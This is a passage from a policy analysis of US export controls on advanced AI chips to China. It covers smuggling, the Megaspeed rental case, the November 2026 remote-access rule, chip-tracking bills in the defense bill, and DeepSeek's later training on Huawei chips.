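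$510 million / $45,000 ≈ 11,000

A single network allegedly moved more chips in a few weeks than the low end of the CNAS estimate for all of 2024. Those were the last weeks before May 15, when the Diffusion Rule would have started requiring a license for orders of that size.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia spent 2025 denying that smuggling was a serious problem. In May Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a large Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, though freight companies move heavier things every day. When the *Financial Times* published its estimate, Nvidia replied that building a data center from smuggled products was a losing proposition because the company gave no support for them. Chinese buyers were paying well above the normal price, so they evidently thought the chips were worth buying anyway.

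Jensen Huang testified at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls. *Newsweek* reported that a Justice Department official knew of no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

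*Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported that Nvidia had announced expanded compliance programs three days before the hearing. Since Nvidia sells mostly through other companies, the value of such programs depends on how far they track chips after the first sale. Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company, suggest that it had not been tracking them far.

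### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply when someone sends a controlled item, or the software or technical knowledge behind it, to another country or user. A customer who rents a chip over the network receives none of these. The customer sends data and instructions to the data center that houses the chip and gets results back.

BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

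For example, since 2023 a Chinese company had needed a license to have 1,000 H100s delivered to its own data center in Malaysia, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. If a Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented them all to the Chinese company for five years, neither company generally needed a license. BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier did need one if it knew the work was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

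Allowing Chinese developers to rent chips abroad has some merit. The chips stay outside China, where the operator can cut off a customer and Washington can put pressure on the operator, whereas neither can recover a chip smuggled into Shenzhen. But a customer who trains a model on rented chips can download the weights and run them anywhere, even after being cut off. An hour on an H100 in Malaysia also provides as much training as an hour on one in Shanghai, so controlling only the chip's location is the wrong approach if the aim is to limit how much computing power Chinese developers have.

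### Megaspeed

Megaspeed built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. Its internal records, which Reuters reviewed, cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They include $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States would not let China buy, as set out in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). (The larger figure in the title is in Singapore dollars.)

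The largest customer in the published entries was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out at the same price:

- $2.12 billion / 615 ≈ $3.45 million
- $1.52 billion / 440 ≈ $3.45 million

This is roughly the price of a standard rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were such racks and Megaspeed filled both orders, Apex paid for about 76,000 chips. Together, these chips have the total processing performance (TPP) of at least 173,000 H100s, which is more than Huawei's maximum output for 2025 and six times SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's whole stock.

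The price also suggests that Apex paid roughly the full cost of the hardware, even though the contracts were for computing power. The arrangement closely resembles a purchase, except that Megaspeed kept the machines. This may matter legally because BIS had tried in 2023 to restrict shipments of chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies.

Whether Megaspeed broke the law depends on where its chips went and who owned it. If it sent chips into China without a license, that was diversion and plainly illegal. If its real parent company was Chinese, it needed a license to receive the chips even in Malaysia. If it was an independent Singaporean company renting out machines in Southeast Asia, its business was probably lawful.

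On diversion, the public evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The internal records do not show any hardware reaching China, and they do not identify the final users of the computing power. Much of the suspicion comes from chips that investigators and reporters had trouble locating. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarizes Bloomberg's findings:

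- Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips that its partners had sold to Megaspeed, and the count was 50,000 too low.
- Nvidia said in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in place. A month later it said it had checked further warehouses that held the missing hardware, without saying how many chips it found.
- Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

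Chips in a warehouse are not necessarily on their way to China, since a company may wait months for a building or a power connection. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which Megaspeed said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and confirmed that there was "no evidence" of illegal transfers. But the inspections prove less than Megaspeed claimed, because chips can be moved after an inspector leaves. Inspectors can also be deceived. In the New York server case, prosecutors say that the defendants used dummy machines to pass inspections.

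Megaspeed's ownership has received less attention. In its blacklisting notice, BIS listed "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singaporean and Thai companies. 7Road is the Chinese game company from which Megaspeed was spun off. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to link Megaspeed through a web of companies to past Chinese state investment. That investment is a reason to ask who controlled Megaspeed when it took delivery of the chips, though it does not make the company Chinese-owned today.

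Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from spare parts that the Commerce Department allowed. The American government's chronology supports this. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list the next month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025.

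A server maker could have supplied them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, mentions an $804 million order for GB300s from Aivres, a Californian supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer that Washington blacklisted in 2023. The two sums are close, so they may describe the same chips. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres. If the chips came this way, Nvidia could technically have kept its promise while Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia's newest products.

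In November 2026, Jensen Huang acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. US officials reportedly suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset, China calls the accusation groundless, and Reuters could not verify it.

On November 23, BIS put Apex, Megaspeed and five affiliated companies on its Entity List, so nobody may send them anything covered by American export rules without a license, which BIS will presumably refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any diversion had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Singapore has its own, into fraud and false statements to suppliers. Liang (2026) reported in *Megaspeed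 on US blacklist* that both were still open.

### The rule of November 16

A week before the blacklisting, the government issued an interim rule aimed at the whole business model. It took effect on November 19, with comments due by January 19, 2027.

BIS attached the new control to the hardware and did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Under the rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the computing power goes to a foreign subsidiary of such a company. If a data center takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips, the change of use requires a license, and Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even for an owner who had no part in the original export.

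"Significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP:

- 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
- 12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

Apex's two orders would exceed this limit more than 200 times over. A smaller customer could still do useful work under it. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 760 H800s could repeat V3's main training run in about five months. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a Chinese customer's cluster among several buildings. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. That arrangement would not work for training one large model, but it would work for running a finished one, because each chip or small group of chips can handle users' requests on its own.

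The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for an online shopper, as long as the supplier files reports. This spares a large and fairly harmless use, but someone must now check that the chips are used only for this, since the same chips can run a language model at night.

A separate provision requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS will judge applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this provision if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption does not allow an American cloud company in Malaysia to rent thousands of chips to ByteDance, because a separate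 requirement limits remote access.

Singapore said it was discussing the scope of the rule with Washington and looking for ways to preserve access for legitimate businesses. Malaysia pointed out that it had required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, and said it was checking whether one of the blacklisted companies, Speedmatrix, had re-exported its chips legally.

The rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own chips. Since early 2025, TSMC and other contract manufacturers have had to presume that any advanced processor ordered from them is a restricted data-center chip, unless BIS has approved the designer or the manufacturer can overcome the presumption in another way. Washington had good reason to require this after TSMC illicitly made chips for Huawei. The new rule removes some of the other ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the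 designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese company designing a phone processor, for example, could therefore find it harder to get TSMC to take the order, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI.

The weakest part of the rule may be its treatment of existing data centers. Those that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or stop. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips will take this seriously, but one that already has all the chips it needs for a five-year contract with a Chinese customer has much less to lose. Morrison Foerster also considers BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, understandably so given the agency's opinions of 2009 and 2014. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*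 (Stan, 2026) adds that Washington may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting their exports to the United States.

### Why the Treasury wrote it

BIS normally drafts chip rules and sends them to other departments for comment, but it announced that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and concluded that the Commerce Department had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end" until the White House forced it to.

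McGuire was reading a lot into one sentence of a press release, but there is other evidence of a dispute. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had stood in the way. Bessent had an interest in blaming Commerce, because the Megaspeed affair was then embarrassing the whole administration. However, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing such a rule itself and hoped it would help answer its critics. Perhaps both accounts are true, and Commerce had a draft that the other departments thought was too late or too weak.

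In 2025 Bessent had described the H20 controls as a negotiating chip, but now his department was tightening controls while Trump prepared for another meeting with Xi, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) observed. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years.

### Compared with the Diffusion Rule

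In one respect, the new rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule it repealed. Suppose Alibaba wanted to rent 10,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model using 5 × 10^25 operations. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved operator to provide them, because the training run is below 10^26 operations. The new rule requires a license, because the cluster is 13 times over its threshold for clusters.

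In most other respects it is much narrower.

| | Diffusion Rule | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders from ordinary buyers | License needed outside 18 allied countries and territories | License needed in five more countries, besides those covered since 2023 |
| Limit per country | 50,000 H100s over three years, or twice that with an agreement | None |
| American cloud companies | At most 7 percent of their chips in any one country outside the allied group | No such limit; monthly reports in the five countries |
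| Renting to Chinese companies | Restricted mainly for training above 10^26 operations | License needed above 12 million TPP, except for recommendation systems |

India and Poland, whose chip purchases the Diffusion Rule would have capped, can again buy as many chips as they can pay for, as long as they don't rent too many of them to Chinese companies. That removes the main diplomatic complaint against the older rule. It also lets smugglers move to other countries, as the Carnegie Endowment had predicted, and the list of five countries makes it fairly clear which ones to avoid.

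American cloud companies benefit most from the change. They can build as much as they like in Malaysia, while a French or Japanese competitor has to apply for a license there. Under the Diffusion Rule, all three could have qualified for the same advance approval.

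## May 2025 to December 2026: the chip bills in Congress

The November 2026 rule works only if someone knows where exported chips are and who uses them, and in the Megaspeed case neither Nvidia nor BIS could account for all the chips. Members of Congress had been working on this problem since May 2025, when they proposed that chips sold abroad include a way to check their location. Other members wanted to limit what the president could let Nvidia sell to China. By December 2026 both ideas were close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach bills to it that might never get a vote on their own.

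### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, the same month BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. His cosponsors included John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, led the Senate version.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export, whether it was bound for Germany or Malaysia. The sponsors hoped that trackable chips would let Washington approve larger shipments to more countries with less paperwork.

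The bill soon became more flexible. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed on-site audits and written certifications as alternatives to electronic checks. By the end of August, Huizenga had offered the bill as an amendment to that year's NDAA, with the deadline doubled to one year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The amendment did not become law. On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

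| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the check must show | Where the chip is | Whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", such as China |
| Method | Location verification on every exported chip | Audits, attestations, electronic location checks or something else, as Commerce decides |
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year |
| When a company must report | It has credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or suffered tampering | A check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern |
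| Stronger checks later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate, within three years at most | Commerce may require them, within four years at most |

The March version is weaker in most respects, but its reporting duty is stricter in one way. If 500 chips in Malaysia stopped responding, the May 2025 text would have let the exporter wait to report until it had credible information that something was wrong. The March text would require the exporter to tell BIS if it could not confirm after a reasonable time that the chips had stayed out of China. This is an improvement because smugglers usually hide what they do, so the exporter might never get credible information.

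On June 28, Huizenga offered a much weaker version for the 2027 NDAA, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), under which Commerce "may" include a reporting duty. The text also let Commerce apply different methods to different regions and companies. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and foreign rivals were selling enough chips without such checks, so a large increase in Huawei's exports could have ended American chip tracking.

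The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need ten more employees for the checks, at $240,000 each per year, for a total of $12 million through 2031. That is about the price of three and a half Blackwell racks, which Megaspeed's customers ordered by the hundred. The estimate covers only the government's work, since exporters and data centers would carry out most of the checks.

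### How a location check works

The electronic method in the bill is "ping-based" verification. Like the timing check in the Diffusion Rule, it relies on the speed of signals in optical fiber, about 200 kilometers per millisecond. It has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
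3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took.

If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way:

5 milliseconds × 200 kilometers per millisecond = 1,000 kilometers

The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometers of the server. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. The random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

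If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, or Jakarta, about 900, could pass a 10-millisecond test. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there over fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fiber, so a smuggler with a perfect radio link could in theory answer in 10 milliseconds from 1,500 kilometers away, but not from Shenzhen.

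The same test would be useless from Hanoi, because Guangzhou is only about 800 kilometers away. Near the Chinese border, the server would have to set a much shorter time limit or compare its timing with other servers' timings.

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is outside China, but a slow one proves little. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore because of a busy network or an indirect cable route. The server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only delay a signal. If even the fastest reply is too slow, someone has to check the chip's location in person.

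Some of the hardware missing from Megaspeed's data centers was reportedly in warehouses, where a ping could not have found it because a boxed chip cannot respond. But investigators could have used the missing responses to identify which chips to ask about, provided that someone had recorded every chip's identity when it was sold.

The check also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If a smuggler could copy the key onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer would pass the check while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Without a copy of the key, the smuggler could not pass by relaying messages through Singapore, because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

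Finally, pinging a chip doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent H100s in Malaysia without moving them from their authorized location, so the Chip Security Act would have made smuggling harder without affecting most of the rental business that BIS restricted in November 2026.

### The arguments over tracking

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected that nobody had tested location methods on this scale. It noted that smugglers can easily fake a device's self-reported location, and that delay-based methods are often unreliable for finding a precise position.

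Both points are correct, but the second matters little here, because a server used only to rule out China can tolerate an error of several hundred kilometers in Singapore. Only an inspector looking for stolen chips would need an address. The lack of large-scale testing is a better reason for caution. If Nvidia had a million chips abroad and the test wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, BIS and the exporters would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate.

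Nvidia's actions make it hard to argue that tracking chips is impossible. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, partly by timing its messages to Nvidia's servers. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. Foster sponsored the bill, so he had an interest in saying so. But on November 30 Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

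Another worry, also behind the H20 dispute of 2025, was that a tracking feature could become a backdoor. Signing a number for a server does not give the server control of the chip. But the software that handles the request could contain bugs, and a data center that keeps its chips off the internet for security would have to open a connection.

Beijing had some reason to suspect that the original bill involved more than a location check. The bill directed Commerce to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include slowing them down or switching them off. Huizenga's June 2026 text dropped the study and stated that nothing in it directed Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needed physical changes to a chip. But the text did not ban such requirements, and Commerce might still find authority for them elsewhere.

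The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argued that timing methods protect privacy because they can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. This is a good answer for a cloud company worried about its customers' secrets, but it would hardly reassure the Chinese government, which did not want Washington to know where the chips were. The May 2025 text covered chips that China could legally buy as well as smuggled ones.

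Some supporters of tracking thought the bill too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objected that the March version required only "periodic" audits. A data center that knows when the auditors are coming can bring in borrowed machines beforehand, so Rehman wanted random inspections like those of nuclear sites.

This criticism seems right, and fixing the problem would cost little. If a tenth of the servers in a data center were missing or fake, an auditor who checked 30 at random would find at least one of them about 96 percent of the time:

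1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

The calculation fails if the operator can choose which 30 the auditor sees or has a week to replace any that are missing. It also assumes that the auditor can recognize a fake, such as the dummy machines alleged in the New York smuggling case. An auditor who asked each machine to sign a random number would have caught those, so the bill's methods would work better together than as alternatives.

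Rehman also criticized the deadlines. If Trump signed the bill at the end of 2026, Commerce could wait until the end of 2027 to require the first checks and until the end of 2030 to require stronger ones. Commerce could act sooner, but the deadlines matter because it did not publish its promised repeal of the Diffusion Rule for 18 months.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Moolenaar said in a statement published by Rep. Bill Huizenga's office that the bill would put this recommendation into practice. FDD Action, a lobbying group that favors tougher measures against China, presented the bill in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) as a way to enforce existing controls. That made it easier to support than a bill that would block sales Nvidia could legally make.

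### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, the bill that most directly threatened chip sales to China. According to Mondaq, it would have required companies seeking to export advanced chips to China to certify that American customers came first. Congress.wiki's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* describes this as a right of first refusal, under which American buyers could have claimed the chips before Nvidia offered them to China.

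For example, suppose Nvidia can deliver 100,000 H200s in a quarter, and American companies want 90,000 of them while Chinese companies want 40,000. Under the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia could sell China at most the remaining 10,000. If American demand rose to 100,000, China would get none. The bill would have worked as a ban during a shortage and had no effect once supply caught up.

This made the bill attractive to American companies that had to wait for chips. Warren and Banks said that startups should not have to wait behind Chinese technology giants. Nvidia replied in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve others, so the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. If that was true, Nvidia could have signed the certificate without losing any sales. The stronger objection is that a company could not plan production for China if any American customer might claim the chips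 at the last moment.

The bill would have done little to keep the H20 out of China. Few American companies wanted that chip, so most would have declined to buy it, and Nvidia could then have applied to export the whole stock to China. A right of first refusal also doesn't cover the resources used to make a chip. An offer of H200s doesn't help an American company waiting for Blackwells, even if TSMC could have used the same factory capacity to make more Blackwells.

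On October 9, 2025, the Senate passed its version of the 2026 NDAA, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 to 20, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. The vote was on the whole defense bill, so it does not mean that 77 senators supported the chip measure. House and Senate negotiators then dropped the GAIN AI Act after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The compromise bill came out in early December, and on December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

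BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 chips kept a weaker form of the idea in its supply conditions. Those conditions also protected factory capacity, so on that point they went further than a right of first refusal. But BIS can change the rule whenever the administration wants, and by May it had approved nearly 880,000 chips under it. Banks and Warren moved on to a bill that would give Congress a role in such decisions.

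### The AI Overwatch Act

Banks introduced the Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30, 2026, with Warren and four other senators, three Republicans and three Democrats in all. The bill would ban the sale of the fastest chips to China and require Commerce to notify Congress before licensing slower ones.

The ban covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, the same limit BIS had set in January. It also covered smaller chips with a performance density of 21 or more. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the TPP limit fell to 4,800, or lower if the chip's performance density was high enough.

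| Chip | Treatment under the April text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Congress gets notice | Memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, above the limit of 1,400 |
| H200 | Congress gets notice | TPP of 15,800 and density of 19.4, both below the limits for a ban |
| B200 | Banned | TPP of 36,000 |
| New chip as fast as the H200 | Banned | On the market after January 1, 2026, with a TPP above 4,800 |

The provision on new chips would have banned even a chip no faster than one Nvidia could still sell with a license. This makes sense given that Nvidia had designed the H800 and H20 to fall just below earlier thresholds. Nvidia could not have built a cheaper or more efficient replacement for the H200 for the Chinese market, which would have left China with an aging chip.

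The bill's memory limit matches the figure that Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers after the April 2025 H20 ban. The bill would thus have put into law the standard that the administration applied to the H20 and then set aside in its trade talks with China.

For chips that were not banned, Commerce would have had to send Congress the license application at least 30 days before approving it. For applications sent between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away, the minimum wait would have been 60 days. Congress would have learned how many chips the exporter wanted to sell, who would use them and under what conditions. Under the existing system, the public learned in November 2026 that BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent at least six months earlier.

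Even with thirty days' notice, Congress would have to pass a measure in both chambers to stop a license that the president supports, and then override his veto by two-thirds majorities. Congress has a similar procedure for large foreign arms sales and has never blocked one this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him. The notice might still discourage a sale that the administration would be embarrassed to defend.

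The statements that the April text required Commerce to certify were a stronger restraint. One was that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. Commerce could hardly certify this for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or BYD, because the Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. The four accounted for 272,000 of the chips BIS had approved, or almost a third.

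Commerce would also have had to certify that a license would not harm the American lead over China in total computing power, which would have been easier. FDD Action (2026), arguing for the bill, quoted Lin Junyang, an AI leader at Alibaba, as saying the American advantage might be "one to two orders of magnitude", or ten to a hundred times. With a lead that large, Commerce could have argued that no single order made a difference and approved many orders one after another.

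Besides subjecting future sales to review, the April text would have canceled every existing license for these chips, including those for the H200, and barred new ones until 14 days after Commerce gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It would also have let American cloud companies that Commerce had designated as trusted send chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license, an arrangement similar in some ways to the one for universal validated end users under the Diffusion Rule.

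In July Banks got a milder version into the Senate's defense bill. An article that the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reproduced says negotiators had shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. Banks's summary, which appears in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), said that for less advanced chips Commerce would have to certify that exports:

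- would not reduce the American supply or divert factory capacity;
- would not violate the existing restrictions on users and uses;
- would not help unauthorized parties use the chips remotely.

The change to the second of these matters a great deal because Commerce had already found that sales to Tencent and Alibaba satisfied its existing restrictions, and could presumably certify them again. The April text would probably have ended most H200 sales, while the bill Banks described in July would let them continue with more paperwork and some congressional attention. Banks presented the bill as writing Trump's own policy into law, which was largely accurate and made it harder for Trump to object.

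Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed the remote-access clause, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If the clause only added the certificate in Banks's summary, it would cover less than the BIS rule of November 2026. The certificate concerns chips that an exporter seeks a license to sell to China, but most of the rental business involves chips that go to other countries. Still, a law would be harder for a future administration to undo than a BIS rule.

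The 18-month ban would have little immediate effect, because Trump had not allowed Blackwell sales to China. It was meant to stop him from allowing them later. He had offered the H200 five weeks after discussing chips with Xi Jinping, and was preparing for another meeting. Under the ban, he could not trade Blackwells for rare earths or soybean purchases. If he signed the NDAA at the end of December 2026, the ban would expire around the end of June 2028, nearly seven months before his term ends.

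The United States had already used the H20 as leverage in negotiations, and China soon declined to buy it. That weakens any objection that a ban would give up useful leverage. A credible ban might even help American negotiators, since they could tell Beijing that the decision was no longer theirs.

### The defense bill of 2026

The MATCH Act, the third bill in the package, would give allies 150 days to align their export controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. The article on Banks's website reported in mid-July that all three bills were in the Senate's manager's amendment, a set of changes that a committee's leaders have agreed on. It presented this as a sign of broad support among senior senators, though the technology industry opposed all three. China also objected, calling American chip restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs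 as threat to global supply chains*).

Negotiators on the defense bill also had to settle disputes that had nothing to do with chips. Senate Democrats voted on July 14 against opening debate on the bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. The House passed its version on July 22. According to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), that version authorized about $1.15 trillion and included the SAVE America Act, a disputed measure on voter eligibility.

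Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to the chip bills. His committee is responsible for export controls, so leaders wanted his consent. On December 3, 2026, he signaled support for the package for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the chip bills in the defense bill.

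That morning Scott opened a hearing with Jensen Huang as the witness. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, replying to Scott, "regretfully" conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. His admission removed one of the industry's arguments against the Chip Security Act, because it is hard to oppose a check on diversion after conceding that it happens.

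Warren also criticized the administration. In her opening statement, she said the question was how Huang had put profit above national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter and said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". The bills he had just endorsed would still let China buy H200s if both governments allowed it.

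Banks also raised an older complaint. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the GAIN AI Act, and asked how Huang could now support it. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal. Two days earlier, in remarks prepared for House investigators, Huang had still warned that restricting American suppliers could help Huawei. Nvidia, which had already told investors to expect no revenue from China, might accept an 18-month ban on Blackwells more easily than a law that gave every American customer first claim on its chips.

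Huang also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of his job in November, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee had authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. Some senators also wanted to summon Nvidia's directors.

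Trump's position on the bills was less clear than his support for Huang. In 2025 his White House helped remove the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. As of July 2026 the administration had not taken a public position on the new package. Bessent's remark in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits suggests little enthusiasm for new conditions on the H200, but it does not rule out support for a ban on Blackwells.

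A veto would be difficult. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him within ten days. He would have a better chance of weakening the chip measures before the final vote, as his White House did in 2025.

By December 4, neither chamber had voted on a final bill. Faisal wrote that day that the text might come out within the week. Warren said the Chip Security Act was meant to tag "any chip that leaves the United States", but the 2026 versions would let Commerce accept an audit or an attestation instead. How much tracking the law required would depend on which version the negotiators had chosen and how Commerce used its discretion. If Congress failed to pass the defense bill before its term ended in early January, the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress led by Democrats.

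## 2025 and 2026: what later evidence says about the DeepSeek dispute

In early 2025, nobody could tell from one DeepSeek release whether chip controls were working. By the end of 2026 there was more evidence. DeepSeek had trained a larger model, Huawei had tried to raise its chip output, and American testers had measured several generations of Chinese models.

### DeepSeek's later models

After V3, DeepSeek went 16 months without releasing a model trained from scratch. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that one reason was a failed attempt to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use. The chips were unstable, their interconnect was slow, and their software was worse than Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the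 Ascends for inference. The newspaper's sources said slow work on the training data also contributed to the delay.

The report relied on anonymous sources, but it fits what RAND's Lin and Heim had written about Huawei's software. It doesn't show that Ascends cannot train a large model. In May 2025 Huawei's own researchers described training one with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascends, at 30 percent of the chips' top speed, compared with the 39 percent DeepSeek had reached on its H800s. Evidently Huawei's engineers could train a large model on Ascends before a skilled customer could, at least that year, even with Huawei's help.

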